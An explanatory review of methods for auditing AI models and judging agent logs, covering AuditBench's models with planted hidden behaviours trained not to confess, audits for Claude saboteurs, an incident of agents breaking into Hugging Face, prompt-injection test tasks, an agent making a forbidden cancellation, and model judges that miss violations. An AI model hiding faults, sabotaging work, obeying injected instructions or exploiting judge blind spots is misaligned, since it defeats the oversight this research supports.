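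The sample has only three or four logs for each behaviour, which is too few to show whether the judge is reliable on any particular one. It also can't rule out uncommon errors, because a judge that made no serious mistake in 40 logs might still make one in every 14.

The elicitation rate depends on how harshly the judge scores, which a rank correlation doesn't measure. Suppose people score five logs 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the judge scores them 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. But the elicitation rate, the share of logs that score at least 7, is 20% by the human scores and 60% by the judge's. Gupta and colleagues checked for this problem by sorting the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed with people best in the low and high categories, and the few large disagreements showed no systematic error. This is reassuring for clear cases, but a log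 that people would score 6 could still fall on either side of the threshold.

### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

Both the investigator's game and Bloom's validation used few models. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, all from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, to find out which tools help an auditing agent most. They planted 14 behaviours, each in four models, including flattery, made-up citations and a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests.

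Two of the four models learned the behaviour from example conversations that demonstrated it, and two from 40,000 invented documents describing a model that had it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that at first the models trained on documents confessed to the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on demonstrations on 9%. The researchers therefore used one of two methods to train each model to stop confessing. The milder method showed the model evasive replies to copy, and the stronger one also showed it confessions to avoid.

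The auditing agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target in all 13 configurations and had one additional tool in 12 of them. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and a judge model counted the run as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

Three of the tools make the target write something other than a normal reply. In text completion it continues raw text, in user sampling it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling it continues a reply the auditor has begun. Training a model not to confess mostly affects how it behaves as an assistant, so it may reveal more in these other forms. Each tool came in a plain version and an assisted version, in which a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts and returned all the results together.

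| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, plain | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Petri's figure is low partly because its standard scenarios concentrate on high-stakes sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. The success criterion is generous to every tool, because an auditor with ten guesses succeeds if just one is right, whereas a developer would have to follow up all ten.

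How the models were trained affected the agent's success as much as the tools did. Averaged over all configurations, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and with the milder method of training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models trained on demonstrations and with the stronger method, and on these models no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Assisted text completion ranked first overall, at 58.0%, because the agent succeeded with it more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. The overall figure implies a success rate of only about 31% on the other models.

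Tools that read or alter the target's internal activity helped on the easiest group of models but slightly hurt on those trained more strongly not to confess. In Anthropic's 2025 game, such tools had been key to winning. A ranking of auditing tools therefore seems to apply only to targets made in a similar way.

### Why a good clue may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool without the agent, by asking a judge model whether the tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check did little to help the agent.

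The agent often hardly used the tool it was given. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often began the target's reply with words the target would probably have chosen anyway. In the assisted versions, the helper model did the varied probing that the agent neglected, which may be why assistance raised success rates so much.

A tool can also distract the agent from a method that was working. Agents with Petri's results questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and many of their questions followed up Petri's themes, such as self-preservation. On the model that defers to users, they identified the planted behaviour in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents without the results. But on the model that withholds information to protect animals, they identified it in only 37 runs, compared with 60.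 Steering the target towards honesty hurt the agents' performance more, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agents investigated those.

Sometimes the agent had the right clue and drew the wrong conclusion. For the model that cheats on programming tests, one tool pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. For the model that grows steadily more enthusiastic, Petri's summaries described theTREND directly, but the agent took it for flattery. The judge that checked the tool's output already knew the planted behaviour and only had to recognise evidence of it, whereas the agent had to identify it from all the things that might be wrong with a model. More capable agents may narrow this gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect.

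### From planted faults to natural ones

Developers want to find faults that nobody planted. The detection rate for planted behaviours is a good estimate of the rate for those faults only if the two kinds are about equally hard to find, and there are reasons to think it could be too high or too low.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that emerge gradually from ordinary training, because brief training on a narrow subject leaves recognisable traces inside a model. The success of text completion suggests something similar. It worked on models that had been trained on 40,000 documents about their own fault and could reproduce the material, whereas a model whose fault emerged from ordinary training would have no such documents to reproduce.

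Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that make some tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden decision rule. The models' chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and they scored 47% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Retraining them by another method repaired much of the damage. One tool, which reads a model's intermediate predictions from its internal activity, improved most at revealing the rule in the models that regained the most general ability.

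Accidents in training add to the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a data error had taught some of their models to add an invented user reply after their own, which happened in about a fifth of the logs they sampled. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, but a subtler accident could go unnoticed and mislead an auditor or reveal that a model had been altered. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether a tool's benefit, as measured in studies such as *AuditBench*, transfers to naturally occurring behaviours.

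Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, made the game more like a real audit. They trained three models from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, using records of real tasks inside the company. Two harmless models served as controls. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 logs for each of the five models, using the settings of a normal pre-release audit. A researcher who usually reviews such audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly.

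The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had provoked sabotage by the other two, and the scores and summaries of individual logs almost always flagged it, but the evidence was lost when the system combined thousands of logs into averages and an overall report. Ten logs that score 10, in a set of 2,100 where the others score 2, raise the average by less than 0.04. The harmless models misbehaved erratically, which hid differences of that size. The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring logs. The averages would have been enough if the saboteurs had been compared with the better-behaved Claude models that Anthropic sells.

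Some evidence also comes from faults that nobody planted. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, divided the incident into four kinds of misbehaviour and gave an auditing agent only a general description of each. The agent provoked all four in a publicly available model, though the rarest took far more attempts than the others and accounted for most of the computing cost. So auditing agents can find natural misbehaviour when they are told what to look for and given enough attempts. Before the incident, however, standard tests didn't measure most of these behaviours.

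### What a clean audit proves

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden behaviour like those in *AuditBench*. The audit detects such a behaviour 58% of the time, the rate of the best tool, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model has the behaviour anyway is:

P(behaviour, given a clean audit) = (0.10 × 0.42) ÷ (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

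The audit has cut the risk by a little more than half. At the 22.2% detection rate for the hardest group of models, the risk falls only from 10% to 8%.

Assuming no false alarms favours the audit. If the audit also raised an alarm on 30% of harmless models, a clean result at the 58% detection rate would leave a risk of 6.3%, because fewer of the clean results would come from harmless models. *AuditBench* can't provide the real false-alarm rate, since every model in it has a planted behaviour.

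After a clean audit, a developer usually learns more from changing the method than from running the same audit again, because a repeat may miss the same behaviours. If five independent audits each have a 50% chance of detecting a hidden behaviour and all find nothing, the risk that the model has one falls from 10% to about 0.3%. But if the auditor always finds the same half of behaviours and never the other half, the first clean audit lowers the risk to 5.3% and repeats don't lower it further. The results in *AuditBench* fall between these two cases. With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but in one group of models it found the opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. A different tool raised that to 15 of 16.

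How much confidence a clean result justifies also depends on the fault. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their agent and a researcher working together would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly sabotaging the company. Three catches out of three support that, but they are also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%. If a model's sabotage always looked like honest mistakes, no single log would be incriminating. An auditor would have to notice that the model's work was worse on average than it should be, and Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents do this effectively.

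## LogicHunter and agent-written software tests

When an auditing agent reports a fault in a model, the report is hard to check unless somebody planted the fault. Bug reports for ordinary software are easier to check, because a tester can send them to the developers and see whether they fix the bugs. *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) used this check on an agent that tests agent frameworks, the code libraries developers use to build other agents. Frameworks handle jobs such as reading a model's tool calls and storing an agent's memory, and a bug in one can affect many of the agents built with it.

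The three frameworks in the study, LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, rarely crash outright. A bug usually produces either an ordinary error message, which a user's mistake could also produce, or a wrong result with no message.

### Valid but unusual inputs

The frameworks declare which inputs they accept, for example with a type hint that requires a quantity to be a whole number or a schema that lists the fields an order must contain. Fuzzing, an older technique, feeds a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs, but the framework immediately rejects most of them. For example, it would reject an order for "banana" pumps before the order reached the code that might contain a bug. An order for one pump would get through but reveal little. LogicHunter looks for permitted inputs that programmers may not have considered, such as the same order placed twice.

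LogicHunter first collects each function's type hints, schemas and documentation, and examples from real projects that show how programmers combine the functions. A generator agent turns this material into a short program, and a fixer agent runs it and repairs any errors. A mutator agent then writes variants that push permitted values to their limits or change the order of the steps. It also adds probes, which are checks on what the result should look like. Without them, a wrong result that raises no error would go unnoticed.

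LogicHunter generated about 40,000 tests. Removing duplicates and failures caused by the tests' own code left 3,259 failures to investigate. An older tool, Fuzz4All, generated about 75,000 tests, and the same filtering left 18.

### Gathering evidence before a verdict

An agent acts as the test oracle, deciding which of the remaining failures are bugs. It can search the documentation, read the framework's source code and run small programs to test an explanation. It must investigate for several rounds before giving a verdict. It counts faults in the framework's code, behaviour that contradicts the documentation and silent damage to data as bugs, but not misuse, confusing design or poor handling of undefined inputs. LogicHunter reports a bug only if the agent reaches that verdict in each of four separate sessions.

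In one case, a probe added the same fact twice to a LlamaIndex database and checked that only one copy was stored, but there were two. The documentation was ambiguous, so the agent opened the source code and found a line meant to reject duplicates. The line compared a fact stored as a list with the same fact written as a tuple, which are never equal in Python. The developers promptly fixed the bug.

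LogicHunter found 40 previously unknown bugs. Developers had confirmed 30 of them and fixed 26 when the study appeared. In 32 of the 40, the framework gave no error message. Four older tools reported no bugs, partly because two look for crashes and the other two mainly try to run as much code as possible. To separate the inputs' effect from the oracle's, Long and colleagues applied LogicHunter's oracle to the older tools' 506 remaining failures and also checked those failures by hand. They found one real bug, which LogicHunter had already reported.

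Two developers labelled 1,000 of LogicHunter's test failures to measure false alarms, and 28 were real bugs. The table converts the published rates into approximate counts.

| Oracle | Real bugs found, of 28 | False alarms, of 972 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, shown only the test and the error | 17 | 41 |
| LogicHunter's agent without its research tools | 10 | 1 |
| LogicHunter's agent without the four-session rule | 24 | 12 |
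| LogicHunter's full oracle | 20 | 2 |

About 91% of the full oracle's reports were correct, and it found 72% of the real bugs. The four-session rule removed ten false alarms but also caused the oracle to miss four real bugs, which is reasonable when a person has to check every report. With only 28 bugs in the sample, the true detection rate could be from about 53% to 85%. This rate also excludes bugs that LogicHunter's inputs never triggered. On 31 bugs that developers had found and fixed themselves, the oracle recognised 61%, compared with 70% for GPT-5.2 without tools. Some of those bugs involved outside services or long workflows, which made it hard to obtain the evidence LogicHunter requires.

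### Agents' tests in large samples

Most agent-written tests come from coding agents, which add them while changing a program. Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) compared 179,732 test files from agents with 24,941 from people in *Beyond Test Presence*. They analysed the text of Python files without running the tests.

Jhanglani and colleagues first looked at assertions, the lines of a test that state the expected outcome. A strong assertion requires something specific, such as a total of €780, while a weak one might require only that a total exists. Of the assertions found, 85.4% of the agents' and 88.1% of people's were strong. But the analysis missed a very common style of Python assertion, and found assertions in only 7% of the human files and 16% of the agents' files. The researchers acknowledge that this invalidates a direct comparison.

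Agents tried more edge cases than people did, meaning inputs at the limits of what a program should handle. They used zero as an input more than twice as often (27.7% against 11.2%) and also used empty values more often. The study found no tests of negative numbers in either group and calls this a blind spot, but a fault in the analysis is the more likely explanation. The analysis searches for the constant −1, which it can never find because Python's parser represents −1 as a minus sign applied to 1.

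The study also pools files from different projects, so a difference between agents and people may be a difference between the projects that use agents and those that don't. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, avoided this problem by comparing changes within the same project, using 114,134 accepted code changes from 391 Java projects. In the pooled data, about 60% of changes altered tests whether or not an agent had taken part. Within the same project, and for changes of the same size, the odds of altering tests were 1.65 times higher when an agent had taken part. Tests added in changes involving an agent were also more likely to check an expected outcome. In the 95 projects they could build, the researchers detected no difference in coverage, the share of the changed code that the tests ran.

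A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others although the program hasn't changed. Jhanglani and colleagues counted code patterns that can cause this, such as random numbers and file access, and found an average of 0.41 per file written by agents and 0.30 per file written by people. These patterns are only warning signs, since a test can use a file and still be stable. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (Berndt, Bach and colleagues, 2026) measured flakiness directly by running tests for four database systems 30 times each. For SAP HANA, a commercial database, 0.07% of the existing tests were flaky, compared with 0.29% and 0.39% of the tests written by two older models. The models' rates for the other databases ranged from almost zero to 0.71%. Thirty runs can miss tests that rarely fail, but flakiness was still much less common than the warning signs suggest.

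Of the 115 flaky tests the models wrote, 72 relied on a row order that the database doesn't guarantee. The models also copied flakiness from the examples they received. When the researchers added an assertion that passes or fails at random to the existing tests, it reappeared in about two thirds of the new SAP HANA tests and half of the new MySQL tests.

### Whether the tests help the agent

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether coding agents solve more problems when they write tests. It analyses 5,000 runs by six models on 500 real faults and requests from Python projects. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files in 83.6% of its attempts and solved 74.4% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote them in 2.4% and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

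Models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four of them, encouraging two to write test files and telling the other two not to.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 |

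None of the differences is statistically significant. The result for Kimi is compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so the experiment doesn't show that its tests were useless, but Kimi processed 49% less input text without them. All the agents could still run a project's existing tests.

The contents of the test files may partly explain the small effect. In the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 lines that printed a value and 5 that checked one. Printed values help an agent see what the program does, but the agent still has to decide whether that is right.

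### How a test can protect a fault

An agent that takes its expected results from the program under test can turn a fault into a requirement. Suppose the laboratory has clarified its spending rule, and an agent writes this code to enforce it:

```python
# Policy: get approval if the day's orders total more than €500.
def needs_approval(orders):
    return max(orders) > 500
def test_two_pumps():
    assert needs_approval([390, 390]) == False
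```

The function uses the largest order when it should add the orders up. The test's author read the function, worked out that it returns "False" for two pumps, and made that the expected result, so the test passes. If somebody later replaces "max" with "sum", the test will fail and the correction will look like a mistake.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this effect with five models and small programs containing faults that were fairly hard to detect. Tests that a model wrote in the same session as the faulty program detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone. Asking the models to reason step by step or check their own work did not close the gap. Coverage was between 95% and 99% with either method, so a developer looking only at coverage would have seen almost no difference.

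In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) studied 318 functions from real Java projects, each with a bug that developers had later fixed. They ran each model-written test on both the faulty and the corrected version. A test exposes the bug if it fails on the faulty version and passes on the corrected one, and endorses the bug if it does the reverse. When models were given the faulty code, 2.98% of their tests exposed the bug and 3.84% endorsed it. When they were given the corrected code, 8.51% exposed it and 0.46% endorsed it.

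These results make it possible to separate the breadth of the cases from the correctness of the expected outcomes:

P(test exposes the bug) = P(test reaches the bug) × P(expected outcome is right, given that it does)

Leaving aside tests that failed on both versions, about 6.8% of tests reached the bug when models were shown the faulty code, and 44% of those had the right expected outcome, so about 3.0% of tests caught the bug. When models were shown the corrected code, 9.0% reached the bug and 95% of those had the right expected outcome, so about 8.5% caught it. Most tests never reached the bug in either case. Seeing the faulty code made tests somewhat less likely to reach the bug, but it had a larger effect on the expected outcome, which was wrong in more than half of the tests that did reach it.

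Developers don't have the corrected code when they need the tests. Zhao and colleagues therefore had a model describe what the faulty function was probably meant to do, then wrote tests from that description alone. The share of tests that exposed the bug rose to 4.50%, and the share that counted the buggy behavior as correct fell to 2.69%. Giving the model the faulty code along with the description helped very little.

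### Cross-checking code and tests

Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, offer a different remedy, a tool called ConVerTest. It has a model write tests and programs separately from the same task description, then uses each to check the other:

1. The model writes a set of test scenarios without expected results.
2. It completes each scenario several times, and ConVerTest keeps the most common version.
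3. Separately, the model writes several candidate programs, questioning and revising each one.
4. ConVerTest runs every test on every program and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
5. It gives each group a score, takes a program from the best group as its reference, and discards every test that this program fails.

A group's score is the number of tests passed multiplied by the square root of the number of programs in the group. Three programs that pass the same 8 tests score 8 × √3 ≈ 13.9, more than the 10 scored by a single program that passes 10 tests.

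Taherkhani and colleagues counted a test as valid if the benchmark's correct solution passed it. On BigCodeBench, one of the two benchmarks they used, 35% of the tests that Google's Gemma 3 wrote in one go were valid. Writing the scenarios first and voting on the expected results raised this to 51%, and cross-checking raised it to 90%. For two stronger models, cross-checking raised validity from 72% to 86% and from 76% to 91%. ConVerTest kept 89% to 96% of the valid tests, and coverage fell by at most two percentage points.

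ConVerTest is only a partial remedy because the same model writes the programs and the tests, and it may misread the description the same way in both. If the laboratory's policy had mentioned only "purchases above €500", most of the programs might have checked each order separately. ConVerTest would then have kept a test that accepts two orders of €390 and discarded one that rejects them.

Shared errors of this kind are common. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then combined the programs' results by majority vote. Voting improved reliability by only 43–44% as much as it would have if the programs' errors had been independent, and by less than 30% as much when one model had written all the programs.

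### What carries over to tests of behaviour

The distinction between testing more scenarios and having correct expectations also applies to audits of models. If the judge wrongly accepts split orders, adding scenarios that lead the purchasing agent to split an order only produces more false passes.

Judges that read logs probably risk copying faults too, although these experiments did not involve such judges. If the target remarks that each order is under the limit, a judge might adopt that interpretation of the rule, much as a test writer adopts the behaviour of faulty code. This is a reason to write the criteria before anyone sees the target's answer. A second judge might adopt the same interpretation, because models tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this overlap is greater among accurate models and those from the same developer.

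LogicHunter's way of gathering evidence would help with factual questions, such as whether the manager approved an order, if the judge could consult the approval system. It would help less in judging whether the target's conduct was acceptable, because there may be no documentation that settles this. Similarly, schemas can keep an auditor's invented tool results in the right format, but they can't make a conversation believable.

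A model can behave differently each time it is run in the same scenario, and the audit has to measure how often it misbehaves. Auditors therefore can't treat these scenarios the way software testers treat flaky tests, which give different results on an unchanged program and are usually repaired or removed. If the purchasing agent splits the order in 3 runs out of 30, discarding the scenario as unstable would hide the violation.

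## An international comparison of model judges with human annotators

Government AI institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Commission have measured how often model judges agree with people about agents' logs. They belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published the full results in January 2026. Two models worked as agents, two others judged the logs, and people labelled the same logs as a reference (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

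### Nine languages and two judges

The exercise used 156 tasks in each language. The institutes took most of them from public English benchmarks and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. About half the tasks concerned fraud and half leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the user's money or private data to someone else. The remaining tasks were harmless requests that an agent could easily carry out unsafely, such as posting a file of tweets when one of them contained a password.

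The right behaviour depended on the type of task. An agent passed a harmful request only by refusing it outright, but failed if it refused a harmless one. The judges read the whole log, then had to identify the type of task and choose from a list of pass and fail outcomes. The discrepancy rate measures how often a judge's verdict differed from the human label:

discrepancy rate = logs on which judge and person disagree about pass or fail ÷ logs that the person labelled pass or fail

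The denominator leaves out logs that people marked "not applicable", for example because a technical failure made it impossible to tell whether the agent would have acted safely.

Judge C, a large proprietary model, had discrepancy rates of 15% to 36%, depending on the language. Judge D, a smaller open model whose developer claims support only for English, had rates of 23% to 41%. In most comparisons, both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Several institutes also published separate rates for the two risks.

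| Language | Fraud, judge C | Fraud, judge D | Leaks, judge C | Leaks, judge D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 16% | 20% | 34% |
| French | 10% | 14% | 20% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 16% | 25% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 44% | 25% | 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% | 38% | 45% | 45% |

For Mandarin Chinese, the Australian annotators reported even higher rates, up to 65% for judge D on leaks. They attributed part of this to logs that people marked "not applicable", which the headline rates exclude.

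The higher rates are worse than they look, because most runs failed. People passed only about 35% of the Kiswahili runs, so a rule that failed every run unread would have disagreed with them roughly 35% of the time. Judge C disagreed on 38% and judge D on 42%. The rule would be useless, since it could never recognise safe behaviour, but it shows why a raw agreement rate needs a baseline. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

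κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that missed the purchasing agent's split orders agreed with the reviewers on 85% of logs, but given how often each side passed a log, they would have agreed on 77% by chance. Its kappa is therefore only (0.85 − 0.77) ÷ (1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.35.

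### How the judges went wrong

The judges sometimes classified harmful tasks as benign, including one that told the agent to transfer money from stolen accounts to a personal account. This mistake reverses the criteria, because completing the task then looks like success. It was avoidable, since the testers already knew the type of every task. The French team wrote a version of the judge's instructions without the classification step, but tried it only as a proof of concept.

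Some judges also passed agents that started on a malicious request and then paused to ask for clarification, because the agents hadn't finished the task. Human annotators failed these agents. The written criteria listed partial execution as a failure, so the judges misapplied them. In other cases, the verdict contradicted the judge's own explanation. One judge chose "outright refusal" from the list even though its explanation described the agent beginning to carry out a task.

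The judges were generally more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. The direction of the error also depended on the type of task. Japan's institute compared one judge's pass rates on English logs with those of its own annotators. On harmless requests that were easy to mishandle, the judge passed agent B 72% of the time and people passed it 28%. Where a file or web page contained a malicious instruction, the judge passed agent A 26% of the time and people passed it 66%. A statistical correction for leniency would therefore need separate error rates for each type of task.

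Some errors came from the language itself. Canada's annotators looked for cases where people gave the same verdict in Farsi as in other languages but the judge did not. They found this in 5% of cases for judge C and 15% for judge D. In one fraud task, the agent had to pose as a salesperson and give a customer a payment code. Both agents complied fully in English and in Telugu, but judge D failed the English run and passed the Telugu one.

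The error rate also varied with the agent being tested. On fraud tasks in Kiswahili, judge D disagreed with human annotators on 22% of agent A's logs and 53% of agent B's. Agent B often asked for more information instead of refusing, which made its behaviour harder to classify. This difference in error rates weakens the case for using automated scores mainly to compare models, because a fair comparison depends on the judge making similar errors on each model.

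### How firm the human reference is

The testers ran each task once per agent and language, so each language's discrepancy rate is based on about 312 logs. At a rate of 36%, the sampling error is about five percentage points either way. The gap between the best and worst languages is much larger than that, but part of it may come from differences between translators and annotators, since each language had its own.

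The tools were synthetic, and some behaved unrealistically. For example, a simulated GitHub search didn't accept GitHub's usual search syntax. Translation errors broke other tools, and agents sometimes remarked that they were in a simulation. These problems mainly affect the agents' pass rates, but a run that breaks down halfway is also harder to judge.

The report doesn't name its models, so readers can't check whether a judge they use was among them. The models are also old by now. The network published its first results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

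The annotators themselves disagreed about some tasks, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some tended to force a pass or fail label, while others readily chose "not applicable". In the national appendices, on what appear to be the same 25 harmless English requests, Japan's annotators passed seven of agent B's runs (28%) and Australia's passed three (12%). Two people would therefore probably also have disagreed in some of the cases where the model judges disagreed with the annotators.

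### Order, length and family preference

Judges can also respond to features unrelated to quality, such as an answer's position in a pair. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges the same pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for one position departed from a half. The departure ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen favoured one position about 69% of the time. Qwen nevertheless almost always gave the same verdict when asked again.

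*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger order bias in four older families of open models. Swapping the order reversed 55.4% of their verdicts, while a judge choosing at random would reverse about half. Order bias can distort comparisons in which a judge picks the genuine log out of two, as in the studies of audit realism, but it doesn't arise when a judge scores one log at a time.

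The evidence on whether model judges favor longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, at most 0.011 for any judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that when one answer was an expanded version of the other, three models clearly preferred the longer answer, Claude slightly preferred the shorter, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Both findings could be right, because length may affect the verdict when it is the main difference between two answers but not when ordinary answers differ in many ways.

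A judge's preference for its own developer's models is difficult to measure because those models may be better. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges rated answers from the same model family. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others, although no judge rated its own output. Familiarity may explain part of this, since judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for that reduced the estimated effect by 61%. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

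Such a preference would matter for audits like Anthropic's, in which an older Claude model judges newer ones. But the one direct test on agents' logs found little sign of it. *AURA-Eval* (2026) took 250 samples from each of four models and replaced the judge from the model's own vendor with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of safe verdicts changed by at most 2.0 percentage points, which could be chance. However, the other two judges on the panel stayed the same and may have masked a bias in the replaced judge.

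### Where judges and people agree

Several recent audits found much better agreement than the joint exercise did. The judge in *SkillForgeBench* (2026) matched people on 96% of 941 decisions about agents' runs, with a kappa of about 0.90. The judge in *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which compared each answer with a known correct one, agreed with people 93% of the time. Its errors were still more often lenient than strict, with 22 false passes and 9 false fails. The judge in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) was stricter, passing only 2 of the 56 runs that people failed.

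Studies that put several questions to the same judge help explain why results vary so much. *ATOD* (Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) examined dialogues with an assistant that handles tasks such as travel bookings, and one of its authors checked 2,880 of the judge's decisions. The judge and the author agreed 94.2% of the time on whether a goal's status had changed, for instance from pending to completed. For 190 suggestions that the user hadn't requested, such as a reminder about a pending booking, they agreed 95.3% of the time on whether the conversation supported the suggestion, but 81.6% of the time on whether it was beneficial. *TimeSage-EV* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 98.4% agreement on whether an agent's claims were faithful and 76.0% on the quality of its analysis.

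People also disagree about subjective questions, which limits how well any judge can do. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time about whether a response broke a given rule, and the annotators agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. Only one person checked the decisions in *ATOD*, so nobody knows whether two people would have agreed about benefit more often than the judge and the author did.

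Model judges can get a question wrong even when it has a definite answer, if the evidence is scattered through a long record. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), judges agreed well with people on narrow checks, such as which files a coding agent had read. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) asked whether numbers in papers written by AI agents came from the experiments the papers described. Two people independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed closely (kappa 0.89). A model given the same evidence as the annotators recognised 95% of the supported numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. All 19 were real values from the wrong experiment, run or measure, so they looked right unless the judge checked exactly what each number referred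 to. In a separate comparison, two judging set-ups assessed the same 30 papers. Each was highly consistent, but one passed 12 papers and the other passed 6.

The joint exercise had several of these difficulties because its judges applied general criteria to whole logs, most of them from translated tasks. In a follow-up on data leaks, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) recommend more detailed criteria to improve the judge's performance. The testers wrote conditions for correctness and safety by hand for every task, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*. The laboratory could likewise have its judge check whether the day's orders totalled more than €500 and whether they were approved beforehand. This is harder with an auditor like Petri, which generates much of the scenario during the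 conversation, because people can write specific conditions in advance only for the parts they have fixed.

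## Four ways of scoring the same customer-service agent

A company whose agent serves customers rarely has a correct answer to compare each conversation with, so it often uses a model to judge whether the agent succeeded. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, scored the same 2,160 episodes, each a complete conversation, in four ways to test whether a model judge can replace an answer key. The episodes come from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent with access to a company's database helps simulated customers under a written policy. Im ran two OpenAI models from April 2025, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks, with twelve runs per model on each task.

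### One forbidden cancellation

In one airline episode, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation, which the policy does not allow. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely.

The benchmark's own test oracle, which Im calls native scoring, compares the final database with the one a correct run would have left. The episode fails this test because the reservation should still exist.

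The judge, also GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls but is not given the policy or the correct final state. It passes the episode. The third scorer is the same judge with the full policy in its instructions. In a sample that people later checked, it passed every forbidden change to the database.

The fourth scorer is a rule that uses no model. It compares whether the task called for a write (a change to the database) with whether the log shows that one succeeded. Here the task called for no write and the agent made one, so the rule fails the episode and labels it a "premature commitment". It would also fail an episode in which the agent never made a required write.

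### How often the scorers agreed

The judge read every log twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. When the two disagreed, the judge was almost always more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed, and failed only 17 that native scoring passed. These counts give a kappa of about 0.07, which means agreement was barely better than chance.

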